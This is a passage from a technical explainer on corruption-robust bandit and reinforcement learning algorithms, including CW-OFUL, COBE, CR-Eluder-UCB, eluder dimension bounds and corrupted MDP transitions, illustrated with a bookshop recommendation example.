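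| Chosen by an adversary each round | Fixed | dC | Between √d·C_∞ and dC_∞ |

The last entry covers linear contextual bandits, the setting for which He and colleagues designed CW-OFUL. Liu and colleagues listed the gap as an open problem in 2024, and no published algorithm appears to have closed it by December 2026. Randomized Phased Elimination does not apply directly because it must draw from the same action set throughout a phase. CW-OFUL can handle changing action sets, but it cannot improve on dC_∞ because it is deterministic.

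The problem is easier when the action sets vary at random. *Mixing Makes Markovian Contexts Cheap for Linear Bandits* (Buyukkalayci, Hanna and Fragouli, 2026) studies action sets that follow a Markov chain unaffected by the learner's actions. Its method replaces the changing sets with one fixed set of average feature vectors. Each vector in the fixed set corresponds to a candidate coefficient vector θ and is the average, over the long-run distribution of action sets, of the features of the best action under θ. A standard linear bandit algorithm chooses among these averages, and the learner plays the best action in the current set under the corresponding θ.

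Apart from noise, the reward is close to that of the average action, provided the current action set is nearly independent of the data used to choose θ. The method therefore withholds each reward from the algorithm for a number of rounds. This delay is of order log T if the chain mixes quickly.

Buyukkalayci and colleagues point out that this approach can also handle corrupted rewards by using existing methods for linear bandits. If Randomized Phased Elimination kept its guarantee when run on the fixed set, the corruption term would be √d·C_∞ for random action sets. The gap would remain for action sets that an adversary chooses.

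## What happens when the learner does not know how much is corrupted?

A bookshop rarely knows how many of its clicks come from bots, but CW-OFUL needs the corruption budget C or an upper bound on it. An overestimate is safe, as Kim and colleagues point out, but it can increase the regret bound. The problem is harder when the learner has no reliable upper bound.

### Guessing the budget

He and colleagues simply choose a guess C̄ and set α = (R√d + √λS)/C̄. The radius allows αC̄ for corruption, which equals R√d + √λS whatever the guess, so only α depends on C̄. Their theorem has two cases:

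- If C ≤ C̄, the regret is Õ(d√T + dC̄) with high probability, because the guess is a valid upper bound. The second term depends on the guess, so the learner pays it even on clean data.
- If C > C̄, the only guarantee is the trivial one that regret is at most of order T. Corruption may have pushed the true coefficients out of the confidence set, and the optimism argument then fails.

He et al. suggest setting the guess C̄ to √T. The term dC̄ then equals d√T, so the regret is Õ(d√T) for every C up to √T. With a smaller guess, the learner would tolerate less corruption without improving the order of the bound, and a larger guess would worsen the bound on clean data. Over a million rounds, the learner can tolerate a corruption budget of 1,000, whereas the bound for the multi-level method of Zhao et al. is 100 times d√T when C_∞ = 10.

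The guess still has a drawback that does not show up in order notation. In the earlier example with two features, an action needs about 340,000 plays to reach full weight when the budget is 1,000. A learner that guesses √T in a run of a million rounds is using that budget, so it may spend a third of the run down-weighting genuine observations.

### Why no algorithm can adapt to a strong adversary

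Jiafan He and colleagues prove that, against a strong adversary, a learner cannot in general succeed by starting with a small guess of the corruption level C and raising it when the data look suspicious, which would otherwise be the better approach. If an algorithm that does not know C has expected regret of at most R_T on every clean problem, then there is a corrupted problem, with C of order R_T/d, on which its expected regret is of order T. Bogunovic and colleagues had already proved this for two dimensions.

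The proof compares two environments that the learner cannot tell apart. Suppose two bookshops each have ten books, one feature per book (d = 10), 100 million visitors (T = 10⁸) and noiseless ratings. Without corruption, the algorithm's regret is at most R_T = 90,000, close to the benchmark d√T = 100,000.

1. In the first shop, one book has a rating of 1/4 and the other nine have 1/8. Nobody corrupts the ratings. Showing one of the nine loses 1/8, so the algorithm shows them at most 720,000 times in total, on average.
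2. The algorithm therefore shows at least one of the nine, say a poetry book, at most 80,000 times on average. By Markov's inequality, it shows this book at most 160,000 times with probability at least 1/2.
3. In the second shop, the poetry book's true rating is 3/8, which makes it the best book. The adversary lowers the rating to 1/8 the first 160,000 times the shop shows it. This takes a budget of 160,000 × 1/4 = 40,000.
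4. While the budget lasts, both shops produce the same data, so the algorithm makes the same choices in both. With probability at least 1/2, it never shows the poetry book often enough to exhaust the budget. It then loses at least 1/8 in almost every round, or about 12.5 million in total.

If the learner knew that the budget was 40,000, it could keep trying the poetry book until the adversary had used up its budget. With this budget, the regret bound for CW-OFUL is d√T + dC = 500,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But the learner would have to do the same for all nine books that look bad. Showing each of them 160,000 times would add 180,000 to its regret in the first shop, twice what the algorithm is allowed there.

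Kim and colleagues extend the argument from noiseless rewards to Gaussian noise by having the adversary subtract the same amount from every reward of the hidden action. If the noise is the same in both environments, the observed rewards are again identical.

In general, the attack needs a budget of 4R_T/(d − 1). CW-OFUL can come within a constant factor of this limit, up to logarithmic factors, by setting its guess of the corruption to C̄ = R_T/d. Its regret is then of order R_T for any corruption up to C̄. The table shows three choices of R_T for d = 10 and 100 million rounds. The second column ignores constants and logarithms.

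| Regret allowed on clean data | Corruption CW-OFUL can tolerate | Budget for the attack |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 (0.001 per round) | 10,000 | 44,000 |
| 300,000 (0.003 per round) | 30,000 | 133,000 |
| 1,000,000 (0.01 per round) | 100,000 | 444,000 |

In each row, the attack makes the algorithm lose at least 12 million with probability at least 1/2. A shop that wants to tolerate ten times as much corruption must accept about ten times as much regret when nobody corrupts the data.

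The theorem also explains why the phased elimination algorithm of Bogunovic and colleagues has an extra C² term in its regret when the budget is unknown. Suppose an algorithm has regret of order √T + C^p for every C, treating d as a constant. Its regret without corruption is then of order √T, so by the theorem, corruption of order √T can force regret of order T. At C = √T the bound is √T + T^(p/2), so p must be at least 2. Wei and colleagues also note that C² is unavoidable against this adversary.

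### Why a weak adversary allows more

If the shop draws its books at random, a weak adversary needs a larger budget to hide the poetry book. It must plan to lower the rating in every round where the book might appear. That could be all 100 million rounds, which would require C_∞ = 25 million instead of 40,000.

This leaves room for an algorithm whose regret is of order √T + C_∞ for every C_∞, without knowing it in advance. The method of Wei and colleagues, COBE (COrruption-robustness through Balancing and Elimination), has such a guarantee. It is a model-selection method, which means that it runs several algorithms with different assumptions and aims to do nearly as well as the best of them. Here the algorithms, called base learners, differ only in the budget they assume. COBE works as follows:

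1. It sets up base learners with guesses 2^k, 2^(k+1), 2^(k+2) and so on, up to the largest possible corruption. The first guess is about √T.
2. In each round, it draws one base learner at random and plays the action that this learner recommends. For i > k, the learner with guess 2^i has probability p_i = 2^(k−i−1). The learner with the smallest guess gets the remaining probability, slightly more than 1/2. Only the drawn learner receives the reward as data.
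3. It runs each base learner with a budget b_i of about p_i·2^i, plus a safety margin, because a learner drawn with probability p_i receives only about that fraction of the corruption.
4. After each round, it compares the rewards of the base learners. If a learner with a small guess has done much worse than one with a larger guess, COBE discards the smallest guess and restarts with the others.

In a run of a million rounds where no corruption exceeds 1, the guesses are 1,024, 2,048, 4,096 and so on up to about a million, and the corresponding probabilities are about 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Guess times probability is about 512 for every learner, so all of them take similar precautions. If C_∞ is 3,000, the learner with guess 4,096 receives about 375 units of corruption, which is within its budget, but the learner with guess 1,024 receives about 1,500, which exceeds its budget.

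### The test that rejects a guess

Let Y_i be the total observed reward from the rounds in which base learner i acted. Then Y_i/p_i estimates what it would have earned by acting in every round. COBE rejects the smallest guess if, for some i < j,

(Y_i + B_i)/p_i < Y_j/p_j − 8( √(t·ln(T/δ)/p_j) + (ln(T/δ) + b_j)/p_j ).

B_i is the regret that learner i's guarantee allows so far if its budget is large enough. The last term allows for random variation and for corruption of learner j's rewards. If the inequality holds, learner i has lost more than its guarantee allows. Wei and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the inequality never holds while the total corruption is at most 2^k, so COBE does not reject a correct guess.

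A guess that is too low can pass the test, but only while its learner's rewards do not fall behind those of the other learners. COBE therefore does not need to determine C_∞. If the adversary spends its budget on corruption that does little harm, the learner with the smallest guess can keep acting in half of the rounds.

The regret bound depends on how quickly the comparison detects a bad learner. Leave out d and logarithms, and let G be the smallest guess that is at least C_∞. The learner with this guess has probability p, acts in about pT rounds and has a budget of about pG. Its regret is therefore about √(pT) + pG. Dividing by p to scale this up to all rounds gives

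√(T/p) + G.

Since p is about √T/(2G), the first term is about √(2G√T), which is at most √T + G. The test keeps the other learners' losses to about the same order, and COBE restarts at most about log T times. G is either about √T or less than 2C_∞, so the total regret is of order √T + C_∞.

This calculation also shows why the guesses start at √T. If they started at 1, p would be about 1/(2G) and the first term would be of order √(C_∞T). Smaller guesses would also bring no benefit, since corruption below √T does not change the order of the bound.

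COBE's random draw matters even if every base learner is deterministic. A weak adversary may be able to predict what each learner would do, but not which one will act. A strong adversary could save its corruption for the rounds in which the learner with the right guess acts. Kim and colleagues therefore stress that the corruption must be fixed before COBE draws the base learner, and that the guarantee depends on C_∞ rather than C.

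### What COBE achieves with different base learners

For linear contextual bandits, Wei and colleagues combined COBE with their inefficient Robust VOFUL. He and colleagues point out that CW-OFUL can take its place. The result is

Õ(d√T + dC_∞),

the same rate that CW-OFUL achieves when it knows C_∞. It requires only about log T copies of CW-OFUL.

For d = 10, a million rounds and C_∞ = 10,000, this bound is 110,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. CW-OFUL with the guess √T has no guarantee if C is also 10,000, but if C is only 500, its bound is 20,000, which is better. C can be this much smaller than C_∞ when an adversary plans large changes to actions that the learner seldom chooses.

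For nonlinear models, Ye and colleagues use the same two approaches. Their algorithm for Markov decision processes can run with a guessed corruption budget against a strong adversary, but it again has only the trivial bound if the guess is too low. Against a weak adversary, using the algorithm as a base learner in COBE gives regret of √(TH·dim·ln N) + dim·C_∞, where dim is the sum of the eluder dimensions over the H steps. In a linear Markov decision process, this becomes d^{1.5}H√T + dH·C_∞.

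Wei and colleagues obtain a sharper result for tabular problems, which have few enough states and actions for the learner to keep separate estimates for each pair. Let Δ be the difference in expected reward between the best policy and the second best. Leaving out other factors, their extended method, G-COBE, has regret of order

min(1/Δ, √T) + C_∞,

where C_∞ also counts changes to the transitions. With Δ = 0.01, C_∞ = 50 and a million episodes, this is 150 instead of 1,050. With S states and A actions, the full bound is min(S²A/Δ, √(S²AT)) + S²A + SA·C_∞, times a polynomial in H.

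COBE alone cannot achieve this, because comparing base learners adds about √T regret even if each would do better alone. G-COBE first runs the base learners for a limited time and picks the policy that the learner with the smallest guess used most often. It then plays this candidate most of the time and occasionally runs an algorithm that chooses among all other policies. If the candidate remains clearly better than the other policies, G-COBE continues this way until the end. Otherwise, it doubles its smallest guess and looks for a candidate again. Once the guess reaches about √T, it switches to COBE.

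The guarantee requires a single best policy, because Δ is zero when two policies tie for best. It also requires every episode to start in the same state or in a state drawn from a fixed distribution, and any departure from that distribution counts as corruption.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

Later research has not removed the divide between strong and weak adversaries. Di and Gu assume a strong adversary in their October 2026 paper, and their learner still has to know C. Kim and colleagues make the same assumption for rewards that are a nonlinear function of ⟨θ\*, x⟩, such as click probabilities. They leave open whether COBE could preserve the finer parts of their bound, which depend on the noise level and on the slope of that function. Tani and Futami give separate regret bounds for learners that do not know C, the size of the noise, or both.

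*Efficient and Optimal Policy Gradient Algorithm for Corrupted Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) assumes a weak adversary and a learner that does not know the corruption budget. The actions are separate and have no features. The adversary changes the expected rewards instead of the observed ones, and its budget is an upper limit on C_∞.

Buyukkalayci and colleagues obtain regret of d√T + d^{3/2}C_∞ when the corruption budget is unknown and the action sets follow a Markov chain. They present this as an extension of an earlier result for independently drawn action sets, which improved on the bound for COBE with Robust VOFUL. COBE with CW-OFUL has a smaller corruption term, dC_∞, and allows an adversary to choose the action sets.

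Even a weak adversary can prevent a learner that does not know C from achieving a very precise regret guarantee. *Decoupling Corruption and Horizon in Robust Contextual Pricing* (2026) studies a seller who sets a price in each round and observes whether the buyer accepts. The attacker must select the rounds to attack before the first sale. Even so, an algorithm that does not know C cannot guarantee, for every C and with probability at least 1 − 1/T, regret of O(C) plus a term that grows more slowly than log² T. The proof compares an uncorrupted market in which the buyer values the product at 1/2 with a corrupted one in which the true value is 1.

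Therefore, no algorithm, even a randomized one, can achieve a bound of O(C + log T) at this level of confidence. This is consistent with COBE's guarantee, because the leading term there is √T and the order notation hides logarithmic factors.

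## Does the method work beyond linear models?

CW-OFUL computes its weights from a matrix of feature vectors, so it only works when expected rewards are linear in known features. A bookshop that predicts clicks with a neural network has no such matrix. Ye and colleagues extended uncertainty weighting to general function classes with an algorithm called CR-Eluder-UCB. Its regret is of order

√(T·dim·ln N) + C·dim,

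where dim is the eluder dimension of the class and N its covering number. The bound is additive, as in the linear case, but it is only useful for classes with a small eluder dimension. Even very small neural networks can have an exponentially large one.

### Uncertainty as disagreement between models

Let z be a pair of context and action, and f(z) its expected reward under a candidate model f. In round t, CR-Eluder-UCB does the following:

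1. It finds the model f̂_t in the class with the smallest weighted sum of squared errors, w₁(f(z₁) − r₁)² + … + w_{t−1}(f(z_{t−1}) − r_{t−1})².
2. For any other model f, it measures the weighted disagreement with f̂_t on past data, D_t(f) = w₁(f(z₁) − f̂_t(z₁))² + … + w_{t−1}(f(z_{t−1}) − f̂_t(z_{t−1}))². The confidence set contains the models with D_t(f) ≤ β².
3. It takes the action with the highest reward that any model in the confidence set predicts. Call the resulting pair z_t.
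4. It computes the uncertainty of z_t, U_t = the largest value of |f(z_t) − f̂_t(z_t)| / √(λ + D_t(f)) over all f in the confidence set.
5. It sets the weight w_t = min(1, α/U_t) and adds the observation to its data.

The ratio in step 4 is large when some model's predictions are close to those of f̂_t on the past data but far from them at z_t. The past data then provide little information about z_t, and a false reward there could change the fit substantially.

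For linear models, this definition gives the uncertainty CW-OFUL uses. If two coefficient vectors differ by v, their predictions for x differ by ⟨v, x⟩, and D_t is vᵀ(w₁x₁x₁ᵀ + … + w_{t−1}x_{t−1}x_{t−1}ᵀ)v. If we replace the constant λ with the ridge penalty λ‖v‖², the ratio becomes |⟨v, x⟩|/√(vᵀΣ_t v). By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, its largest value over all v is ‖x‖_{Σ_t⁻¹}. In the earlier example with 99 crime novels, 3 poetry books and λ = 1, two models that differ only in their poetry coefficients, by v, give a ratio of |v|/√(v² + 3v²) = 0.5, the same uncertainty as before.

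The definition also works without features. Suppose a reader buys every book that costs no more than some unknown limit, and the shop sells books at $5, $10, $15 and $20. The class has five models, with limits of $0, $5, $10, $15 and $20. The reader has refused three books at $20, and the fitted model predicts that the reader buys nothing. With λ = 1, full weights and all five models still in the confidence set, the uncertainty at $20 is 1/√(1 + 3) = 0.5. At $15 it is 1, because the model with a limit of $15 also predicts all three refusals. If the reader had refused three books at $5 instead, the uncertainty would be 0.5 at every price, because any model that predicts a purchase at a higher price also predicts one at $5.

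### The eluder dimension

The regret of an optimistic learner depends on how often it can meet an action with high uncertainty. In the linear case, the elliptical potential lemma limits this to about d times. For general classes, Russo and Van Roy introduced the eluder dimension in *Learning to Optimize Via Posterior Sampling* (2013). The definition has two parts:

- A point z is ε-independent of earlier points z₁, …, z_m if two models f and g in the class satisfy (f(z₁) − g(z₁))² + … + (f(z_m) − g(z_m))² ≤ ε² but |f(z) − g(z)| > ε.
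- The eluder dimension at scale ε is the length of the longest sequence in which, for some ε′ ≥ ε, every point is ε′-independent of the points before it.

In the price example, for any ε below 1, the sequence $20, $15, $10, $5 qualifies, because a refusal at one price never rules out a purchase at the next. No price can appear twice, since two models that agree on it once will agree on it again. The eluder dimension is therefore 4. With 1,000 prices it would be 1,000, because it counts surprises in the worst possible order. But ln N would be only about 7, and a learner could find the limit with about ten well-chosen offers.

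The functions f(x) = θx, with θ and x between 0 and 1, are a simple linear example. Any two of them differ by vx for some v of at most 1. A new point x is ε-independent of the earlier ones only if x is larger than ε and x² is larger than the sum of the earlier squares, so that sum more than doubles with each new point. For ε = 0.01, the squares must exceed 0.0001, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0004 and so on. The 15th must exceed 0.8192, and a 16th would have to exceed 1.6384, which is impossible because x is at most 1. The eluder dimension is therefore 15, or roughly 2 log₂(1/ε). With d features, a learner can meet such a sequence in each of d directions. *Understanding the Eluder Dimension* (Li, Foster and colleagues, 2021) gives matching upper and lower bounds of order d·log(R/ε) for coefficient vectors of length up to R.

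The covering number N alone is not enough to bound the regret. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023), a set of lecture notes by Foster and Rakhlin, gives an example with k actions, where one has reward 1 and the others have reward 1/2. The class has only k models, so ln N is ln k, but the learner may have to try most of the actions, and its regret is at least of order k. The eluder dimension is also about k, so it accounts for this difficulty.

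### Why the linear proof breaks

The analysis of CW-OFUL turns weighted regression into ordinary regression by replacing each vector x with √w·x. This works because √w·⟨θ, x⟩ = ⟨θ, √w·x⟩, so the rescaled problem is still linear. In general, though, a class of models is not closed under rescaling. In the price example, every model predicts 0 or 1, but with w = 0.25 the rescaled prediction for a purchase is 0.5, so the rescaled model is outside the class.

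When all weights are 1, the eluder dimension limits the uncertainties. We take the observations at which the maximizing model f and the fitted model f̂_t disagree by between ε and √2·ε, and sort them into rows, placing each observation in the first row whose earlier entries leave it ε-independent. No row can hold more than dim observations. An observation in row j is ε-dependent on the earlier entries in each of the j − 1 rows above it. Since f and f̂_t disagree by more than ε at this observation, their squared disagreements in each of those rows add up to more than ε². D_t(f) is therefore at least (j − 1)ε², and the squared uncertainty is at most 2ε²/((j − 1)ε²) = 2/(j − 1). Each row contributes at most dim terms, so the squared uncertainties sum to about dim·(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …), which is dim up to logarithms.

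With weights, the proof needs a bound on the sum of w_t·U_t², as in the linear case. The rows still guarantee a squared disagreement of (j − 1)ε² on past data, but in D_t each observation's squared disagreement is multiplied by its weight. If the past observations have weight 0.01 and the new one has weight 1, the bound becomes 100 times larger.

Ye and colleagues solve this by dividing the observations into groups with similar weights. They form about log₂(T/λ) groups according to the size of the disagreement, so that squared disagreements within a group differ by a factor of at most 2. The denominator of the uncertainty lies between √λ and √(λ + β²), and these limits differ only by a constant factor when λ = ln N and β² is of the same order. The uncertainties in a group, and therefore the weights, then also differ by at most a constant factor.

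For example, let ln N = 10, C = 1,000 and α = √10/1,000 ≈ 0.0032, with λ + β² at most 20. In the group with disagreements between 0.35 and 0.5, the uncertainties lie between 0.35/√20 ≈ 0.08 and 0.5/√10 ≈ 0.16, so the weights lie between 0.02 and 0.04. To bound the uncertainty of a new observation, the proof leaves out past data from other groups, which can only make the bound larger. Within the group, the weights in the numerator and denominator cancel up to a factor of 2. Summing over all groups gives about dim times two logarithmic factors.

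### The regret bound

The rest of the proof resembles the one for CW-OFUL. The weights are chosen so that w_s times the disagreement at z_s is at most α√(λ + β²) for every model in the confidence set. A falsification of size |c_s| can therefore add at most about αβ|c_s| to the squared radius, and all the falsifications together can add at most about αβC. The confidence set contains the true model if β² is at least of order ln N + αβC, so a radius β of order √(ln N) + αC is enough.

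The uncertainties then add up as they did for CW-OFUL, with dim in place of d, so the regret is of order

(√(ln N) + αC)·(√(T·dim) + dim/α).

With α = √(ln N)/C, the radius is of order √(ln N) and the regret is Õ(√(T·dim·ln N) + C·dim). For linear models, dim and ln N are both about d, so the bound becomes d√T + dC, the same as for CW-OFUL.

With ordinary regression and a squared radius of order ln N + C, the corruption term would be √(dim·CT), which corresponds to OFUL's √(dCT).

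### Which classes have a small eluder dimension?

The algorithm is defined for any function class, as the term "general function approximation" suggests, but its guarantee depends on dim. The table gives known bounds on dim at scale ε. The theorem of Ye and colleagues sets ε = √(ln N/T), which shrinks as T grows. The bound therefore weakens only slightly if dim grows logarithmically in 1/ε, but it can become useless if dim grows as a power of 1/ε.

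| Function class | Eluder dimension, up to constants |
|---|---|
| Any functions of k separate inputs with values 0 and 1 | At most k |
| Linear functions of d features | d·log(1/ε) |
| Quadratic functions of d features | At most d²·log(1/ε) |
| Generalized linear functions with slope between μ and L | At most (L/μ)²·d·log(1/ε) |
| Parities of d bits | At most d |
| A single ReLU neuron with d inputs | At least (1/ε)^{d/2}, times a factor c^d |

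The bound for quadratic functions comes from Osband and Van Roy's *Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (2014). It has the same form as the bound for linear functions because a quadratic function is linear in the d² products of features.

A generalized linear function applies a fixed increasing curve, called the link function, to ⟨θ, x⟩. For click rates, a common choice is the logistic curve, which keeps predictions between 0 and 1 and has slope p(1 − p) at click rate p. If click rates range from 1% to 50%, the slope ranges from 0.0099 to 0.25, so (L/μ)², the squared ratio of the largest slope to the smallest, is about 640. With d = 10 and C = 1,000, the corruption term is about 6.4 million even without the logarithm. That exceeds the number of visitors for a shop with a million of them, so the shop gets no guarantee. Li and colleagues left open whether the factor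 (L/μ)² is necessary. *Eluder dimension* (2026) has since proved a lower bound for generalized linear models that also depends on how much the slope varies.

Li and colleagues used parities to show that a class can have a small eluder dimension even when a generalized linear model needs many features to represent it. Otherwise, as *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains, regret bounds in terms of the eluder dimension would add little to what was already known. A parity takes some subset of d yes-or-no traits and returns 1 or −1 depending on whether the number of yeses is even or odd. Two parities that agree on some points also agree on every sum of those points modulo 2. A new point where they disagree must therefore be linearly independent of the earlier ones, so the eluder dimension is at most d. Yet any generalized linear model with an increasing link function needs at least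 2^{d/2} − 1 features to represent all parities. With 20 traits, the eluder dimension is at most 20, but such a model needs at least 1,023 features.

### Neural networks

A ReLU neuron, the basic unit of many neural networks, computes max(⟨θ, x⟩ + b, 0). Li and colleagues prove that the eluder dimension of a single neuron is at least (R/(4ε))^{d/2}, where d is the number of inputs and R bounds the length of the vector (θ, b). For d = 20, R = 2 and ε = 0.05, this lower bound is 10¹⁰.

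The proof places many points on the unit sphere, far enough apart that the inner product of any two is at most 1 − ε. Each point u has a neuron max(⟨u, x⟩ − (1 − ε), 0) that equals ε at u and 0 at every other chosen point. A learner that sees zeros at the other points therefore learns nothing about the value at u. A bookshop would face this problem if its model allowed for a book that appeals only to readers with one particular combination of tastes.

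In *Provable Model-based Nonlinear Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, Dong, Yang and Ma (2021) independently proved a lower bound of order ε^{−(d−1)}. At ε = √(ln N/T), this is at least of order T/ln N for d = 3. The first term of the regret bound, √(T·dim·ln N), is then at least of order T, so CR-Eluder-UCB has no useful guarantee for a neuron with three or more inputs, even on clean data. *Conservative Dual Policy Optimization for Efficient Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) contains a similar calculation for earlier optimistic methods.

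Part of the difficulty lies in the problem itself. Dong and colleagues show that for this class, every algorithm needs at least order ε^{−(d−2)} samples in the worst case to find a nearly optimal action, even when rewards are noiseless. The reward is zero except in a small region, which the learner has to find by chance.

But optimism can also fail on easy problems. In another example by Dong and colleagues, the true reward is linear, and the learner's class consists of two-layer networks that can add a narrow peak to a linear function. An optimistic learner keeps trying possible locations of the peak. Each attempt rules out only a tiny share of the possible peaks, so the learner needs exponentially many samples. A learner that assumed a linear reward would need few. CR-Eluder-UCB is also optimistic, and when C is zero it gives every observation full weight. *Statistical Complexity and Optimal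 Algorithms for Non-linear Ridge Bandits* (2023) finds a related failure when the reward is a nonlinear function of ⟨θ\*, a⟩. An optimistic learner may spend many rounds on actions almost orthogonal to θ\*, from which it learns very little.

Dong and colleagues propose a more modest goal, finding an action that is better than all similar actions but not necessarily the best overall. Their algorithm reaches this goal without optimism, and its guarantee does not depend on the eluder dimension. However, the algorithm assumes noiseless rewards, so it offers no protection against corruption.

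These results concern the worst case over all parameter values a network could have. Uncertainty weights may still work for trained networks, but the theory would not explain why.

### When an informative action has a low reward

Optimism can be inefficient even for simple finite classes. Foster and Rakhlin describe a bandit with k ordinary actions and log₂ k "cheating" actions. Each cheating action has a reward of 0 or −1, which reveals one binary digit of the best action's number. With k = 1,024, a learner can identify the best action by trying each of the ten cheating actions a few times. An optimistic learner never tries them because no model in the class gives them a positive reward, so its regret is of order √(kT).

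The shortcut still works under corruption, but corruption increases its regret. A budget of C can shift the average of 4C rewards by at most 1/4, which is too little to turn a 0 into a −1. Ignoring noise, a learner that knows C can therefore try each cheating action 4C times and still read the digits correctly. Its regret from doing so is of order C·log₂ k. By contrast, the corruption term of CR-Eluder-UCB is at least of order C·k, because the ordinary actions alone give the class an eluder dimension of about k.

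### The cost of computing the weights

Ye and colleagues describe CR-Eluder-UCB as computationally efficient whenever the learner can solve the weighted regression efficiently. This condition covers step 1, but the learner must also search the confidence set for the most optimistic model and for the model with the largest disagreement ratio. In the linear case, both searches have closed-form solutions. For a finite class of N models, the learner can check every model, which is feasible for ln N = 10 (about 22,000 models) but not for ln N = 100 (about 10⁴³).

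*Taming the Monster Every Context* uses a very similar ratio, the largest squared disagreement between two models under one distribution of actions divided by their average squared disagreement under another. For general classes, computing this ratio even once is a nonconcave maximization problem, which can be slow, so the paper replaces it with an upper bound that is easier to compute. In experiments with neural networks, researchers usually replace the supremum with the disagreement among a small ensemble of networks.

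### Methods that need only a regression oracle

Another family of algorithms avoids both optimism and the eluder dimension of the full class. These algorithms treat regression as a black box, called an oracle, which takes data and returns a model with small prediction error. The learner then chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend on the model's predictions. For k separate actions, a common rule is inverse gap weighting, which chooses action a with probability

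p(a) = 1/(ν + γ·Δ_a),

where Δ_a is the difference between the highest predicted reward and that of a, and ν makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the predicted click rates of three books are 10%, 7% and 2%. With γ = 100, the shop shows them with probabilities of about 0.67, 0.22 and 0.11. With γ = 1,000, which suits a more accurate model, the probabilities are about 0.96, 0.03 and 0.01.

On clean data, this gives regret of order √(kT·ln N), regardless of the eluder dimension of the class. With 10 books, a million visitors and ln N = 100, that is about 32,000. The model can be a neural network as long as the regression works. Because every book has some chance of being shown, the learner doesn't have to infer the value of a book it never shows. It only has to generalize from one visitor to another, which Foster and Rakhlin describe as easier than generalizing from one action to another.

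OE2D, the algorithm in *Taming the Monster Every Context*, extends this idea to large action sets. It divides the rounds into epochs and starts each one by fitting a new model to data from the previous epoch. It needs only about log T regressions, but on clean data it assumes that contexts are independent draws from a fixed distribution, whereas CR-Eluder-UCB allows contexts to change arbitrarily.

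OE2D also has a guarantee under corruption, where C is the number of corrupted rounds and the adversary must make its changes before the learner acts. If the learner knows C, the regret is

Õ(√(T·D·(C + ln N))),

where D is k for k separate actions and about d when rewards are linear in d features for each context. According to the paper, an earlier method with an online regression oracle achieves the same rate.

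The corruption term √(DCT) contains a factor of √T because OE2D uses ordinary regression, in which C corrupted rounds can add an error of order C to the sum of squares. CR-Eluder-UCB would have the same kind of term without its weights. Both bounds apply to the adversary in the OE2D model if it corrupts only rewards and all rewards lie between 0 and 1, because the number of corrupted rounds is then at least the sum of the corruption.

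Ignoring constants and logarithms, the OE2D bound is about 100,000 for a million visitors, ten books, ln N = 10 and 1,000 corrupted rounds. The CR-Eluder-UCB bound is 20,000 if the eluder dimension is 10, but exceeds the OE2D bound once the dimension is above about 75. For a neural network with an eluder dimension of 10¹⁰, only the OE2D bound is informative.

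## What if transitions are corrupted as well as rewards?

An adversary can only falsify rewards in a bandit, but in a Markov decision process it can also change which state follows an action. Suppose a visit to the bookshop has H = 20 steps. A visitor who sees the first volume of a series usually goes on to the series page and clicks 4 more times on average during the rest of the visit. A rival publisher has infected some visitors' browsers and redirects those visitors to an error page, where they click on nothing more.

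If the shop estimates Q-values by backward regression, as LSVI-UCB does, its target for each step is the observed reward plus the estimated value of the next state. Deleting a click on the first volume lowers the target by 1, while a redirect lowers it by 4. The first volume then looks worse than it is, and so do the pages that lead to it, because the targets for earlier steps include the estimated values of later states. A redirect also changes the rest of the visit, so the shop gets up to 19 steps of data about the error page instead of data about what visitors do on the series page.

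### Why the adversary needs a budget

When transitions are fixed, a learner can cope with an adversary that sets the rewards freely in every episode, as long as regret is measured in those rewards. Schlisselberg, Lancewicki and Mansour (2026), in *Online Learning in MDPs with Partially Adversarial Transitions and Losses*, explain why this does not extend to adversarial transitions. Algorithms for adversarial rewards rely on a policy's occupancy measure, the probability of each state and action at each step. The policy's expected reward is the sum of the rewards weighted by these probabilities, which stay the same from one episode to the next if only the rewards change. An adversary that controls the transition at a single step can change them, so that the same policy reaches the series page in almost every visit today and in almost none tomorrow.

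If the adversary controls every transition without limit, regret grows exponentially with H. Schlisselberg and colleagues cite a 2026 result by Wang, Ji, Shi and Zou that the best achievable regret, measured against the best policy that may use the whole history of the episode, is about √((SA)^H·T) for S states and A actions. With 10 states, 10 actions and 5 steps per episode, the average regret per episode falls below 1 only after about 10 billion episodes. Regret grows exponentially because the learner sees only the transitions it takes. If it could see all the transition probabilities after each episode, its regret would no longer be exponential in H, but finding a good policy would still be computationally hard.

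Schlisselberg and colleagues study an adversary that controls only Λ fixed steps of each episode. Their algorithm keeps separate records for each way the vulnerable steps can turn out. Given that a redirect leads to a certain page, the probabilities of everything else stay fixed, so the learner can still estimate them. The number of cases multiplies with each vulnerable step, and the leading term of the regret is

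H·S^Λ·√(T·S·A^(Λ+1)).

With one vulnerable step in the example above, this term falls below 1 per episode after about 2.5 million episodes. If the learner does not know which steps are vulnerable, regret grows as T^(2/3) instead of √T.

A corruption budget C instead lets the adversary corrupt any step but bounds the total change. Neither limit implies the other. An adversary that fully controls one step in every episode needs a budget of order T, so a bound with a term proportional to C guarantees nothing. If the adversary instead redirects 100 of a million visits, scattered over all the steps, its budget is small but the learner can't trust any step.

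### The first defence

*Corruption-robust exploration in episodic reinforcement learning*, by Lykouris, Simchowitz, Slivkins and Sun, gave the first algorithm for corruption in both rewards and transitions. In the paper's setting, a weak adversary controls everything that happens in C of the episodes.

In bandits, action elimination resisted corruption better than optimism. But the paper shows that in an episodic problem, plain elimination, which chooses at random among the actions not yet ruled out, can have regret exponential in the episode length H.

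A combination lock illustrates the difficulty. Each of its 20 steps offers two actions, one leading onwards and the other to a dead end, and only the last step brings a reward. A learner that chooses at random reaches the end about once in 2²⁰, or roughly a million, attempts. Until then it has no evidence against any action, so it cannot eliminate any. An optimistic learner does far better, because its bonuses draw it back to the furthest step it has reached and the untried actions there.

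The new algorithm, SUPERVISED.C, combines the two ideas. Like the earlier bandit method of Lykouris and colleagues, it uses layers, and layer ℓ learns from about one episode in 2^ℓ. For each state and step, a layer slow enough to receive little corruption rules out any action whose highest plausible value is below another action's lowest plausible value. It passes the remaining actions to the faster layers, and each layer acts optimistically among the actions it receives.

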